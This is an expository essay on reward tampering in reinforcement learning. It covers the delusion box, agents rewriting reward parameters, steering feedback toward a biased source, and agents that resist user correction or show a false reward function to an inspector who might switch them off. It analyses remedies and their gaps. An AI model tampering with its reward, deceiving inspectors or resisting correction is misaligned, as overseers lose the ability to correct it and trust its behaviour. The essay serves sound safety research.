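# Tampering Routes Left Open for Embedded Agents by the Standard Remedies Against Reward Tampering

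## Embedded agents, reward tampering and the three remedies

Reward tampering occurs when an artificial agent improperly influences the process that produces its reward. It arises in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act in ways that maximize its reward. If the program can reach the machinery that computes the reward, altering that machinery may earn it more reward than doing the task. Researchers have proposed three design changes, all of which alter the agent's objective rather than block its access to that machinery. In the first, the agent judges its plans by its current reward function. In the second, its reward depends on the state of the world instead of on what its sensors report. In the third, it learns what its user wants in a way that its own actions cannot steer. An agent with all three changes still runs on hardware, learns from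 imperfect data and has accidents, so some routes to a corrupted reward stay open.

### Reinforcement learning and embedded agents

In reinforcement learning, an agent takes an action at each step, the environment moves into a new state, and the agent receives an observation and a numerical reward. A reward function assigns the reward to the state. In chess, the states are board positions, and the reward is zero until the game ends, then 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and -1 for a loss. The agent searches for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that brings the highest total reward over an episode. Some agents find a policy by trying actions out. Others also have a world model, a learned predictor of what follows from their actions, and use it to plan. Most work on tampering concerns agents that plan.

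The usual mathematical models of agency place the agent outside its environment. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with Alexei, a character who plays a video game. He sees only the screen and touches only the controller, and nothing that happens in the game can alter his brain. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealized agent that weighs every computable environment and picks the action with the highest expected reward, is in the same position. A second character, Emmy, lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. The paper lists four features of agents like her: they lack well-defined input and output channels, they are smaller than their environment, they can reason about and improve themselves, and they are made of the same sort of parts as everything around them.

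An embedded agent is a physical part of the environment it acts on, so its actions can change its own parts. Every robot is embedded in this sense. Its reward program runs on a computer, the result travels along a cable or a network, and the camera that feeds the program sits on a bracket, which an arm capable of assembling a gearbox can probably reach.

### What "reward" refers to

The word "reward" can refer to four things, which agree when everything works but can differ under tampering. If a user wants a robot to bring diamonds to a goal area and leave rocks outside, that wish is the intended reward. The specified reward is the goal as the designer writes it down, say one point for each diamond in the area and minus one for each rock. The implemented reward is what the running program actually computes, including the effects of bugs and later changes to the code. The observed reward is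 the number that the reward process delivers to the agent.

A reward can also be corrupted after it is computed, before it reaches the agent. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes an inner reward from the reward the agent observes. A "self-delusion function", which depends on the state of the world, converts the first into the second. If the agent has rigged its reward sensor to always report 1, the function returns 1 for every inner reward. The agent never sees the inner reward, so it cannot tell from the observed reward whether the sensor is accurate.

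### Tampering and the exploitation of a flawed reward

An agent can collect reward without doing the task and without tampering with the reward process. Ring and Orseau give a simple example in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. A designer wants a robot to explore and rewards it for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, but the robot soon finds that driving in circles satisfies both conditions. The reward function has not been altered; it described exploring poorly from the start. Researchers call this reward gaming, and use "reward hacking" for both gaming and tampering.

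Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a tampering agent as one that changes the objective to match reality instead of changing reality to match the objective. It might, for example, alter the program so that every state counts as a goal state. They also separate tampering from two other ways in which a reward process can change. The user may correct it, which the agent should at least tolerate, and accidents or outsiders may damage it, which the agent should prevent. To tolerate the user's corrections while preventing damage from other sources, an agent needs some way to tell where a change comes from.

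Everitt and Hutter sort tampering by which part of the reward process the agent interferes with. The most direct form is changing the reward function itself. In one of their hypothetical examples, a reinforcement learning program that administers a computer system inspects a suspicious process and finds a variable in memory that correlates almost perfectly with its own reward. It raises the variable far beyond its normal range, then encrypts the system with its own key so that nobody can lower the value again. A partly real example is a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves. An agent could in principle use it to rewrite its score.

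If the reward function is trained on human feedback, an agent can also tamper with the feedback. A robot that finds rocks easier to carry than diamonds might ask its user a leading question so that the predictable answer, "rocks", enters the training data. A city-management system that learns from residents' votes on a website might discover that it can submit its own votes. In both cases the reward function still works as designed, but on corrupted data.

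The agent can also falsify the reward function's input. Everitt and Hutter's example is a robot that glues a picture in front of its camera, so that the reward function registers a finished task. The general version is the delusion box, which Ring and Orseau introduced in 2011. They split the environment into an inner environment and a box that all observations pass through on their way to the agent. Each of the agent's actions has two parts, an ordinary action for the inner environment and a small program for the box to run. At the start, the box leaves observations unchanged. An agent that receives its reward as part of its observations can program the box to output 1, the highest possible reward, at every step.

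Whether the agent does so depends on how likely it thinks the box is to exist. Suppose honest work would bring an average reward of 0.5. Using the box is worth at least the probability that it exists, since the agent gets 1 if it does. Leaving it alone is worth at most 0.5 if the box exists and at most 1 if it does not. Once the probability passes two thirds, using the box has the higher expected reward, and Ring and Orseau assume that exploration has already raised the agent's estimate as high as necessary. They extend the argument to agents that pursue a goal defined on their observations and to agents that try to predict their observations. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids constant use of the box, because the box hides the information it seeks. Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" and "arguments", and claim full proofs for only some of them.

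Many authors call such behavior wireheading, after James Olds and Peter Milner's 1954 experiments, in which rats pressed a bar to send current into the reward center of their own brains. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, regards the delusion box as a precise analogy to those experiments for agents that receive a reward signal, but notes that no analogy can be that exact for agents without one.

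### The rocks-and-diamonds gridworld

Everitt and Hutter test their ideas on a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds. The user wants diamonds in the goal area and no rocks. Two tiles hold the reward function's parameters, one for diamonds and one for rocks. At each step, the agent's reward is the number of diamonds in the goal area times the diamond parameter, plus the number of rocks there times the rock parameter. The diamond parameter starts at +1 and the rock parameter at -1, so the implemented reward initially matches the intended one. But whenever the agent stands on a parameter tile, that tile's parameter switches between +1 and -1.

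The grid is drawn with three rocks and one diamond. We can use the rule to work out, for each setting of the parameters, which contents of the goal area earn the most, what reward the agent then observes at each step, and what those contents are worth to the user.

| Diamond parameter | Rock parameter | Best contents of the goal area | Observed reward per step | Worth to the user per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
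| +1 | -1 | the diamond | 1 | 1 |
| +1 | +1 | the diamond and three rocks | 4 | -2 |
| -1 | +1 | three rocks | 3 | -3 |
| -1 | -1 | nothing | 0 | 0 |

A standard agent maximizes the observed reward, so it aims for the row with the 4. It walks over the rock tile once, which leaves both parameters at +1, and then fills the goal area with everything it can move. The detour and extra pushing take a few steps, but in a long episode the three additional points per step easily make up for this. The user ends up worse off than if the agent had never moved.

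In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter describe a variant with mechanics from the puzzle game "Baba Is You". The rules appear as words on the grid, and the agent can push the word "reward" from diamonds to rocks. Since the grid has more rocks than diamonds, the agent gets the most reward by pushing the word first and then collecting rocks.

### Reading incentives from a causal influence diagram

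Everitt and Hutter analyze the gridworld with a causal influence diagram. In this graph, squares stand for the agent's decisions, circles for chance events and diamonds for utilities, the quantities that the agent maximizes. Solid arrows represent causal influence, and a dotted arrow into a decision marks information that the agent has when it decides.

The graph covers three time steps of the gridworld. Each step has a circle for the positions of the agent, the rocks and the diamond, a second circle for the setting of the reward parameters, and a reward node with an arrow from each circle. The agent's first action influences both the next positions and the next setting of the parameters. Paths from this action to later rewards represent honest work if they go through the positions and tampering if they go through the parameters.

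In such a graph, an agent can influence only what lies downstream of its decisions, and it has a reason to influence only what lies upstream of its utility. The agent may therefore gain by controlling a node on a directed path from a decision to a utility. If every path from the node to the utility runs through the agent's own later decisions, however, the agent can gain only better information from the node. Everitt and Hutter count only the incentive to control a node as a tampering incentive.

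This means remedies can be described as changes to the graph, each of which removes a particular path. It also limits what the graph can establish, because an incentive indicates how an agent will behave as it becomes more capable, assuming it has grasped the general structure of its environment. A given trained system's behavior also depends on the training algorithm, the training data and even the random seed. The system may not take an open path because it has not found it.

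### Judging plans by the current reward function

The obvious defense is to isolate or encrypt the reward process. Everitt and Hutter do not expect this to work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most barriers, so they look for objectives that give the agent no reason to tamper.

Their remedy for changes to the reward function is current-reward-function optimization. To evaluate a plan, the agent uses its world model to simulate the states that would follow, and it scores them all with the reward function in place at the time of planning, even if the plan would change that function. In the gridworld, flipping the rock parameter and filling the goal area now scores 1 for the diamond minus 3 for the rocks, or -2 per step, while bringing in the diamond alone scores 1. The agent can foresee that flipping the parameter would raise its future observed reward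 to 4, but it doesn't use that number in the calculation. In the diagram, the rewards the agent optimizes now depend on the current parameter setting. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter point out that the agent would still benefit if that setting were different, but the setting comes before the action, and no arrow leads from the action back to it.

The design needs what Everitt and Hutter call query access, the ability to compute the reward of a state the agent has never visited. This should often be feasible where a computer program produces the reward. The design is easily confused with a more common one, in which a planning agent learns to predict the reward signal from experience. The more common design does not protect against tampering, because the agent's model also predicts the tampered reward. If the agent crosses the parameter tiles by accident a few times, it will learn that high rewards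 follow and start planning to get them.

Everitt and Hutter trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on Gödel machines, theoretical agents that can rewrite any part of their own code, including the reward function. In Schmidhuber's design, the agents evaluate simulated futures by their current reward function. Stephen Omohundro argued informally in 2008 that agents would try to keep their goals intact. Several authors then formalized the argument, including Orseau and Ring in a companion to the delusion box paper. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt and three colleagues concluded that the possibility of self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of modifying itself and evaluates the future by its current utility function.

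The requirement of anticipation points to a choice that the designer still has to make. After a change of the reward function, the agent's later actions will follow the new function, and a plan that it made under the old one may never reach its end. A change-considering agent takes this into account. It works backwards from the last step of the episode, and for each possible setting of the parameters it calculates what its later self would do. A change-ignoring agent plans as if its present reward function would guide all its future actions, which is false whenever the function changes. (Everitt and Hutter's terms are TI-aware and TI-unaware, or in the revised version TI-considering and TI-ignoring, where TI stands for time-inconsistency.)

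The difference is clearest when the reward function starts out wrong. Suppose the designer swapped the two parameters, so that rocks count +1 and diamonds -1. Both agents will start to move rocks into the goal area, because three rocks score 3 under the current function. When the user comes to correct the mistake, the change-considering agent foresees that after the correction it will remove the rocks and bring in the diamond, which scores -1 under the current function. It therefore has a reason to keep the user away from the tiles. The change-ignoring agent gives its plan the same score whether or not the user makes the correction, so it does not resist, and afterwards it plans with the corrected function.

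A change-ignoring agent does not protect its reward function from accidental changes. Even if the parameters are set correctly, it will walk across a parameter tile when the shortest route to the diamond crosses it, and from then on it will pursue the wrong goal. By the standard that Everitt and his colleagues set in 2016, self-modification is not harmless for such an agent, because it does not anticipate the consequences. A change-considering agent would take a longer route to avoid the tile. The designer therefore has to choose between an agent that protects its reward function from both accidents and its user, and one that accepts correction but does not protect the function from accidents. The learning algorithm may even settle this choice by default. Everitt and Hutter cite earlier work by Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, according to which SARSA, which learns the value of the policy it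 is following, may naturally produce change-considering behavior, while Q-learning, which learns the value of the best policy regardless of what the agent does, may naturally ignore changes.

Everitt, Kumar and Hutter ran a small experiment on the variant with the movable word. They used a version of the current-reward-function agent that does not plan. It learned separate estimates for the number of rocks and the number of diamonds in the goal area, and always maximized whichever one the current rule rewarded. A standard agent quickly discovered that moving the word brought more reward, while the current-reward-function agent did not tamper. The standard agent received more observed reward but collected far fewer diamonds. The experiment confirms that the idea works where the designer can tell the agent exactly which objects encode the reward, but a computer that holds a real reward program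 would not come with such labels.

### Attaching reward to the state of the world

Judging plans by the current reward function does not protect against the delusion box, and Ring and Orseau remark in a footnote that even a Gödel machine would not be safe from it. Suppose the gridworld's reward program counts the diamonds in a camera image of the goal area. The agent simulates a future in which it has stuck a photograph of ten diamonds in front of the lens. It applies the current reward function to the image the camera would then deliver and gets a score of 10, without any change to the reward function.

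Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed a remedy in response to Ring and Orseau and to Daniel Dewey, who had argued that agents with human-designed rewards would alter their environments to maximize reward without doing what their designers intended. Hibbard's agent first infers a model of the environment from its history of actions and observations, then computes utility from the state of the environment according to that model. He gives the example of his dogs, which are out of sight. He is confident they are in the kitchen, and since he hears nothing, he believes they are resting. He cares about how the dogs are doing and judges this from his mental model, even though the model itself came from observation. A film on television changes what he sees without changing what he believes about the dogs, because he knows films are make-believe.

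In the gridworld, the agent's world model predicts that if the agent follows the plan with the photograph, the camera will show ten diamonds but the one real diamond will stay where it was. World-state utility depends only on the diamond's position, so the photograph adds no utility. It may even reduce utility, because an agent that can no longer see the goal area will find it harder to push the diamond there. Under this kind of utility, accurate observations are useful to the agent because they help it do its task.

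Hibbard acknowledges a limitation of this remedy. The designer writes the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so the function cannot refer to parts of the model directly. It must instead contain specifications, such as descriptions, images or measurements, that will later match structures in the model the agent learns. This is not a problem in chess, where the designer can program the complete model in advance, but writing such specifications is impossible for an environment about which nobody knows anything. The physical world lies between these cases, and specifications for it may fail to match anything, in which case the agent fails or keeps searching. Hibbard also provides for a training phase, in which the agent acts to learn its model before the final utility function takes over. He gives two worked examples to support the claim that such agents do not delude themselves,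 but notes that he has no proof for a broad class of agents.

The agent has access to the world only through its model, so "the state of the world" in the utility function always means the state as the model represents it. For example, the agent counts a diamond as being in the goal area if its model places one there. Everitt and Hutter therefore use the term "belief-based rewards".

### Learning the reward without steering it

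Neither of these remedies helps if the reward function is a poor statement of what the user wants. An agent that correctly applies a flawed function to an accurate model of the world will still exploit the flaw. A common response is to let the agent learn the reward function from user feedback as it works, so that the user can object when the agent finds a strategy that scores well but does harm. However, the agent can then influence the feedback.

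Everitt and Hutter extend the gridworld to show this. Before the episode begins, the user's true parameters for diamonds and rocks are each set at random to +1 or -1, and the agent does not know the result. It can visit an expert, who reports both values correctly, or a fool, who always reports +1 for both. A naive reward model takes the answers at face value. If all four combinations are equally likely and there are still three rocks and one diamond, an agent that asks the expert will bring in whatever the user values and can expect an average reward of 2 per step, which is also what the user gets. A standard agent asks the fool instead, because it then brings in everything and observes a reward of 4 per step, even though the average benefit to the user is 0.

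Current-reward-function optimization only partly fixes this. A change-considering agent treats new feedback as a threat to its present goal. Everitt and Hutter describe a version in which the expert and the fool chase the agent to give it their opinions, and it runs from both. Once one of them catches it, it adopts that one's values and from then on runs only from the other. A change-ignoring agent does not run, but it also has no reason to look for the expert, so it wanders until it meets one of them by chance.

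The third remedy, uninfluenceable reward learning, makes the reward depend on facts about the user that the agent's actions cannot change. Everitt and Hutter take the term from Armstrong, Jan Leike and colleagues. They find the same approach in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a 2016 framework by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in which a machine must infer a person's goal from their behavior. In the remedy's direct form, the agent's objective is the intended reward itself, which the agent never observes. The agent starts with a probability for each possible intended reward and updates it by Bayes' rule, using a model of how likely each piece of feedback would be if that reward were the intended one.

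An agent that would exploit the fool under a naive reward model has no reason to visit him once it has a correct description of how feedback relates to the intended reward. The fool reports +1 whatever the truth is, so his answer leaves the probability of each value at one half and the expected worth of any arrangement of rocks and diamonds at 0. A visit to the expert raises that expected worth to 2. But the agent never observes the intended reward, so it cannot learn this relation from data. The designer has to supply it, including the ways the agent's own behavior might distort the answers.

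The other form of the remedy keeps the ordinary reward model but changes the feedback it receives. The designer fixes a safe policy in advance, which in the gridworld could be to walk straight to the expert and ask. The agent can follow any policy, but it scores its plans with the reward function that the reward model would have produced from feedback received under the safe policy. To estimate that feedback, the agent infers from its actual experience what the user probably wants, then simulates the safe policy. Visiting the fool cannot change what the expert would have answered, and visiting the expert is still worthwhile because it is the quickest way to learn that answer.

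A programmer has to take care when combining either form with planning. Everitt and Hutter warn against a shortcut in which the agent makes its best guess at the intended reward from the data so far and scores all simulated futures by that guess. This would turn it back into a change-ignoring agent. In the gridworld, its best guess at the outset gives every arrangement a value of 0, so a trip to the expert appears to gain nothing. The agent has to simulate the learning that would take place in each future and score that future by what it would have learned by the end.

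## What the combined agent is shown not to want, and on which assumptions

A combined agent's objective has to contain all three remedies. The first two can be written as one formula, and the third, reward learning, then replaces one of the formula's terms.

### The combined objective

Suppose the gridworld's reward program watches the goal area through a camera. At step t, a standard agent looks for the plan with the highest expected value of

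R(Oₜ₊₁; θₜ₊₁) + R(Oₜ₊₂; θₜ₊₂) + … + R(Oₘ; θₘ).

Here Oᵢ is the camera image at step i, θᵢ stands for the reward parameters at that step, R is the rule that turns the two into a number, and m is the last step of the episode. The agent can raise this sum by moving diamonds, by spoiling the images or by changing the parameters. Current-reward-function optimization replaces every later θ with θₜ, the parameters the agent holds now. World-state utility replaces each image Oᵢ with Bᵢ, the belief state at step i, which is the state of the world as the agent's present world model predicts it. With both changes, the agent maximizes

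E[ R(Bₜ₊₁; θₜ) + R(Bₜ₊₂; θₜ) + … + R(Bₘ; θₜ) ],

where E is the average over the futures that the model considers possible.

The agent uses its world model to simulate each candidate policy to the end of the episode. It scores every simulated belief state with θₜ and adds up the scores. It then takes only the first action of the best policy, receives a new observation and repeats the calculation with whatever parameters it then holds. A change-ignoring agent simulates the same candidate policy to the end, even if the policy alters the parameters early on.

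A designer might prefer the agent to follow its initial parameters instead of its current ones. Everitt and Hutter point out that such an agent would depend on its memory of the initial parameters, which could be changed too. An agent that follows its current memory of the initial parameters raises much the same questions as one that follows its current parameters.

The remedies can be combined because they change different parts of the decision rule. Everitt and Hutter divide the rule into an outcome principle, which gives the probability of each outcome under a policy, and a utility function, which compares the outcomes. The choices of θₜ and Bᵢ concern the utility function. Whether the agent ignores or considers changes to its parameters concerns the outcome principle.

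The gridworld shows why an agent needs more than one remedy. Everitt and Hutter describe a version in which the agent can pick up fake diamonds that move with it and cover parts of its view. Suppose the agent can also flip the reward parameters. It considers three plans: bringing the one real diamond to the goal area; flipping the rock parameter and bringing the diamond and all three rocks; or leaving the goal area empty and using the fakes to make it look as if five diamonds are there. The reward rule gives the following scores per step once each plan is complete.

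| What the agent maximizes | Bring in the diamond | Flip the rock parameter and bring in everything | Tape up five fake diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| R(Oᵢ; θᵢ), the observed reward | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| R(Oᵢ; θₜ), with current parameters only | 1 | -2 | 5 |
| R(Bᵢ; θᵢ), with world-state utility only | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| R(Bᵢ; θₜ), with both | 1 | -2 | 0 |

With only one of the two remedies, the agent still has a tampering plan that beats honest work. With both, honest work scores highest.

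Once the agent also learns its reward, θₜ is no longer given. The score for each step of a simulated future becomes R(Bᵢ; Lₜ(D)), where Lₜ is the agent's current learning process and D is the feedback it would have received by the end of that future. If the agent treats the intended reward itself as its objective, Lₜ consists of its starting probabilities and its model of how feedback relates to that reward. If it relies on a safe policy, Lₜ consists of that policy, the model that simulates it and the reward model that interprets the simulated answers. Everitt and Hutter regard both forms as current-reward-function optimization at a higher level. The agent can change its estimate of the reward, but it evaluates every future with its current learning process. They draw the combined diagram for the first two remedies, but only sketch how reward learning would join them by holding the current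 learning process fixed.

### Why a missing path counts as a proof

An instrumental goal is an event that the agent can cause and that in turn raises the quantity it maximizes. In a causal influence diagram, such an event has to lie on a directed path from an action to a utility. Suppose a variable X, such as the setting of the rock parameter, has no directed path to a utility. Forcing X to any value then leaves the expected utility unchanged, because a utility depends only on the variables upstream of it. To prove that the agent has no instrumental goal to influence X, it is therefore enough to check that no directed path from an action to a utility in the diagram passes through X.

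Some paths disappear when the analyst deletes irrelevant dotted arrows. A dotted arrow into a later decision is irrelevant if the information it carries cannot raise that decision's expected utility, given everything else the agent knows. The analyst can find these arrows with d-separation, a graphical test of whether the known variables block every connection between the information and the utilities still to come.

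A path in the diagram shows only that an agent could gain from tampering. Everitt and Hutter therefore say that standard agents "may" have an incentive to tamper with the reward function, since an agent whose reward function already assigns the highest reward to every state gains nothing by changing it. A missing path rules out a gain whatever numbers one attaches to the diagram. This proof depends on the diagram being accurate, because each missing arrow is an assumption that one thing in the world does not directly affect another.

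### The claims about each remedy

Everitt and Hutter make separate claims for agents that consider changes to their reward function and agents that ignore such changes. For an agent that considers them, a path runs from its first action to the next reward parameters, then to its second action, and then to the third state and that state's score under the initial parameters. The agent therefore has an instrumental goal to preserve its reward parameters.

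The claim about a change-ignoring agent requires two diagrams. One shows reality and still contains the path just described. The other shows the future the agent plans for, in which the second action is chosen to suit the initial parameters, whatever the tiles show by then. The arrow from the new parameters to the second action is irrelevant in that diagram, and removing it leaves no path from the parameters to any score. The agent therefore has no instrumental goal to change or protect its parameters.

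The 2016 paper on self-modification by Everitt et al. supports both claims without diagrams. In its model, every action has two parts, an ordinary action in the world and a choice of the agent's next utility function. The modelled agent can make any modification at any time, which exaggerates what a real agent can do. If even such an agent finds no modification attractive, weaker agents should not either.

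The paper compares three ways of valuing the future. A "hedonistic" agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. In the paper's example, a chess program that submits its moves as text finds a bug that lets it submit a command replacing its utility function with one that always returns 1. If γ is the factor by which the agent discounts each later step, the replacement is worth 1/(1 − γ), the highest total possible. When γ is 0.9, that total is 10.

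An "ignorant" agent is change-ignoring, and it is indifferent to self-modification. Two policies that differ only in the modification they make at one step have exactly the same value, because neither the observations the agent expects nor the utilities it assigns depend on the modification. An optimal ignorant agent may therefore modify itself or not.

In the paper's terms, a realistic agent is change-considering. A proof by induction shows that every policy this agent installs in itself will choose actions that score as high on the original utility function as those the first policy would have chosen. The proof covers only situations that the agent actually reaches. It also leaves open whether the chess program would tamper with the chessboard program to make it report wins that never happened, which would leave the utility function unchanged but give it false input.

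World-state utility is the remedy for false input. With it, the agent can gain from the camera only through the information the camera provides. In the diagram for this claim, one variable represents the camera's condition, such as which parts of the view have fake diamonds taped over them. If reward depends on images, a path runs from the action through the camera and the image to the reward. With world-state utility, the scores depend on the state of the world, and the image affects only the agent's later actions. Everitt and Hutter make this claim for an agent whose reward function is fixed. A learned world model may also have no clear boundary between diamonds and pictures of them, which makes it harder to attach the utility to the right part of the model.

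The claim about reward learning concerns feedback. If the objective is the intended reward itself, each score depends on the state of the world and on what the user wants. The second was settled before the agent acted, so no path leads to it from any action. Feedback leads only to the agent's later actions, which means that the agent can gain only by making it more informative. This also follows from Bayes' rule. Whatever policy the agent follows, the average of the probabilities it expects to hold later must equal the probability it holds now:

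E[ P(intended reward | future data) ] = P(intended reward).

For example, suppose the agent assigns a probability of one half to the user wanting rocks. It expects a visit to the expert to move that probability to either 1 or 0 with equal chance, so the average is still one half. The agent can plan to make its estimate more certain, but it cannot plan to push it towards rocks. The form with the safe policy avoids the path because the agent's actual behavior does not affect what the user would have answered under that policy.

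### Which claims hold for all three remedies together

The argument about the change-ignoring agent assumes that the agent sees the whole grid, and the argument about the camera assumes a fixed reward function. An agent that sees only part of its world and can rewrite its reward function meets neither condition, so analyzing it requires the combined diagram for the first two remedies. If the scores depend only on Bᵢ and θₜ, both results can hold at once. A path through the later parameters would need an arrow from them to the world or to the scores, and a path through the camera would need an arrow from the images to the scores.

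Seeing only part of the grid does make one condition harder to meet. If the agent sees where every rock is and knows how its actions move the rocks, it can learn nothing more from the reward parameters about where the rocks will be next. The arrow from the parameters to the later action is then certain to be irrelevant. If some of the grid is hidden, the parameters may provide information about the rocks, for example because the user changed the parameters after seeing a rock that the agent cannot see. The arrow then has to stay in the diagram.

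The result about feedback still holds when reward learning is added, because world-state utility changes how scores depend on the world without creating a path from the agent's actions to the user's wishes. But the learning process Lₜ is a program stored in physical memory, so in reality there is a path from the first action to the stored process, then to the agent's later actions and the scores. The preservation incentive therefore also applies to the rules for learning the reward. An agent that considers changes to these rules has a reason to stop its designers from correcting them.

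An agent can ignore changes to one of its parts while considering changes to another. Everitt and Hutter suggest making a learning agent ignore changes to its model of how feedback relates to the intended reward, so that it does not resist when the designers correct that model. The combined agent should therefore ignore changes to its learning process but still consider what it may learn from new feedback. If it also ignored what it may learn, it would have no reason to visit the expert.

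A combined agent that learns has a reason to make its estimate of its reward parameters more accurate, so the claim that it has no interest in those parameters does not carry over unchanged. It is indifferent only to the process that produces the estimate. Even this indifference may be difficult to secure, because a designer's correction to the learning process is itself evidence about what the user wants. An agent that learns from everything it observes will learn from the correction too, and may then gain from provoking corrections. Holding the current learning process fixed does not obviously prevent this, because that process might count corrections as feedback.

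### The assumptions behind the claims

Several arrows that the proofs leave out could exist in a real system. The table lists the main assumptions and what each rules out.

| Assumption | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Private reward function | The reward function affects the world in some way other than through the actions the agent chooses |
| State-based reward function | The score of a future depends on the reward parameters in that future |
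| Uninformative reward function | The reward parameters give the agent information about the world that it does not otherwise have |
| Private world model | The agent's world model affects the world in some way other than through the actions the agent chooses |
| Discrete time | The agent changes how often steps occur or how long they last |
| Well-defined action and observation channels | The agent and the world affect each other outside these channels |
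| One fixed task | The agent's task changes while it works |

The proofs in the 2016 paper depend on a similar assumption, which Everitt and his co-authors call modification independence. The agent's predictions and utilities may depend on its ordinary actions and observations, but not on how it has modified itself. They consider this assumption reasonable for predictions if nothing in the environment responds to the agent's internal changes.

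### A reward function that others can read

Agents generally try to preserve their goals, but *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) describes an exception. An agent may want to change its goals so that it always honors contracts, because others will then be more willing to make deals with it. The review cites work by LaVictoire and colleagues (2014) in open-source game theory, which studies players who can read one another's programs.

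Suppose the gridworld agent has its one diamond in the goal area and meets a second robot that owns two. The second robot can read the agent's reward function, and it offers to add its two diamonds if the agent first rewrites that function so that the agent will later give one back. By the agent's current function, the deal eventually yields 2 per step instead of 1, so a change-considering agent rewrites its reward function. In the diagram, an arrow now runs from the reward function to the state of the world, which the agent's current parameters score.

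A change-ignoring agent also accepts the deal, but it wrongly expects 3 per step because it plans as if its later self would still follow the old function and keep all three diamonds. It would even accept a contract that required it to hand over all three. Its indifference to its reward function no longer protects it from bad changes or gives it a reason to leave the function alone.

The same problem could arise without a second robot. Suppose a user reads the reward parameters once a day and switches the agent off if they look wrong. The parameters then affect whether the agent can go on working. If the designer has swapped the two parameters by mistake, the agent has a reason to make them look right before the inspection, because it expects to move more rocks if it stays on. If it flips both tiles, it repairs itself by accident, since from then on it plans with the correct values. If it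 instead shows the user a false copy, the mistake remains. Reading an agent's reward function and acting on the result is an ordinary form of supervision, so the privacy assumption is hard to satisfy.

### A reward function that carries information

The agent may also change its reward function to learn something from the user's reaction. Suppose a closed crate holds either a diamond or a rock with equal probability, and only the user knows which. If the agent flips the rock parameter, the user will reset it at once if the crate holds a rock, since the danger is then immediate, and a step later if it holds a diamond. The agent can tell what the crate holds by seeing when the parameter's tile is reset.

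Under the current parameters, bringing the crate in without knowing its contents has an expected score of 0 per step, the average of 1 and -1. Leaving it outside also scores 0. If the agent learns the contents, it can bring in a diamond and leave a rock outside, which raises the expected score to 0.5. In a long episode, this gain is worth the detour to the tile.

Everitt and Hutter would class this as an incentive to obtain better information, which they do not count as an incentive to tamper. But the agent still alters its own reward function without permission. It also plans with the wrong parameter until the user resets the tile, and a change-ignoring agent leaves this loss out of its calculation. If the agent could look inside the crate, it would learn nothing new from the parameter and would no longer have this reason to flip it.

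### A utility function that rewards modification

The third case concerns the utility function itself. According to the review by Everitt and colleagues, the argument that agents preserve their utility functions requires anticipation, the use of the current function, and a function that does not itself endorse modification. They warn that the last condition may fail, especially when the agent learns its reward.

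A learned reward model might pick up a false pattern and add 5 points at every step where the rock parameter is +1. The current reward function would then depend on future parameters. A change-ignoring agent plans to flip the tile and bring in only the diamond, for an expected score of 6 per step. A change-considering agent foresees that it will also bring in the rocks after the flip, which makes the score 1 - 3 + 5 = 3. Both scores are higher than the 1 per step that either agent would get by leaving the tile alone. Judging plans by the current function therefore cannot prevent the tampering, because that function itself rewards the flip.

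Everitt and his co-authors exclude this case by defining utility functions that cannot refer to modifications at all. They consider the opposite approach, a utility function that punishes every modification, and reject it as unnecessary. Some modifications are useful, such as those that speed up the agent's computations without changing its behavior much, and it may be difficult to write a function that permits only these. A designer who writes a reward function by hand can fairly easily leave out any reference to the reward parameters. A learned function may refer to them unless the designer limits its inputs.

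Even when explicit references are excluded, some modifications can be harmful from the user's point of view. According to Everitt and his co-authors, a change-considering agent whose utility function changes as it learns will want to modify itself to stop learning. It may also stop itself from exploring, because trying uncertain actions usually lowers its expected utility. In both cases, the agent behaves correctly by the standard of its current utility function. Uninfluenceable forms of reward learning avoid the first problem because the agent's target stays fixed while it learns.

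### Channels, time and the limits of the model

The assumption of well-defined channels is doubtful for embedded agents, since Demski and Garrabrant list the lack of such channels as a feature of these agents. Everitt and colleagues likewise call the usual picture of separate action and observation channels unrealistic for robots that are part of the world they interact with. For example, a robot's motors heat its processor, and its memory can fail when someone drops the robot, but neither event is an action or an observation. Copying also makes it unclear where a single agent ends, because several instances of one program can act in the world at the same time.

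Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that these assumptions may fail for self-improving agents that copy themselves across machines. They hope that the right interpretation of observations and time will make the model valid in many situations that do not seem to fit it. This is plausible for a robot arm with a fixed controller, where an engineer can list most of the ways the arm and its computer affect each other, but less so for a program that can rent more computers. Time is a related weakness, since an agent that controls its own clock might spend more steps in high-scoring states.

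The model is also simpler than many training systems. Everitt and Hutter analyze a single agent that maximizes one reward and learns throughout its life. They leave out populations of agents that evolve together, extra rewards that encourage exploration, and systems in which one learner receives data from several actors. They expect most such systems to be essentially like ordinary reinforcement learning, but say that some of the diagrams may need changes. For example, an extra reward for surprising observations would create a new path from the camera to the agent's objective.

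### Four ways in which a route can stay open

A residual route is a way the reward process can still become corrupted when the combined agent is in use. It may exist because an assumption fails, as with the contract, the crate and the false bonus. The diagram then lacks an arrow for an influence that exists in reality, so the proof does not apply to the system the designer built.

A route may also stay open because the part of the system that optimizes is not the agent the proof describes. Everitt and Hutter treat the planner and its world model as one agent. If a training algorithm optimizes the planner separately, the world model becomes part of the planner's environment, and the planner may learn to exploit the model's errors.

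Corruption can also happen without the agent seeking it. The proofs show that the agent has no reason to damage its reward process, but they do not show that it has a reason to avoid damaging it. A cleaning robot may spill water on the cable that carries its reward because the shortest route passes the cable.

Finally, the definition of tampering may not cover the fault. If the reward program had a bug before the agent first acted, the agent can pursue the wrong goal without changing any part of the reward process.

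## Whether the agent gains by corrupting its own beliefs

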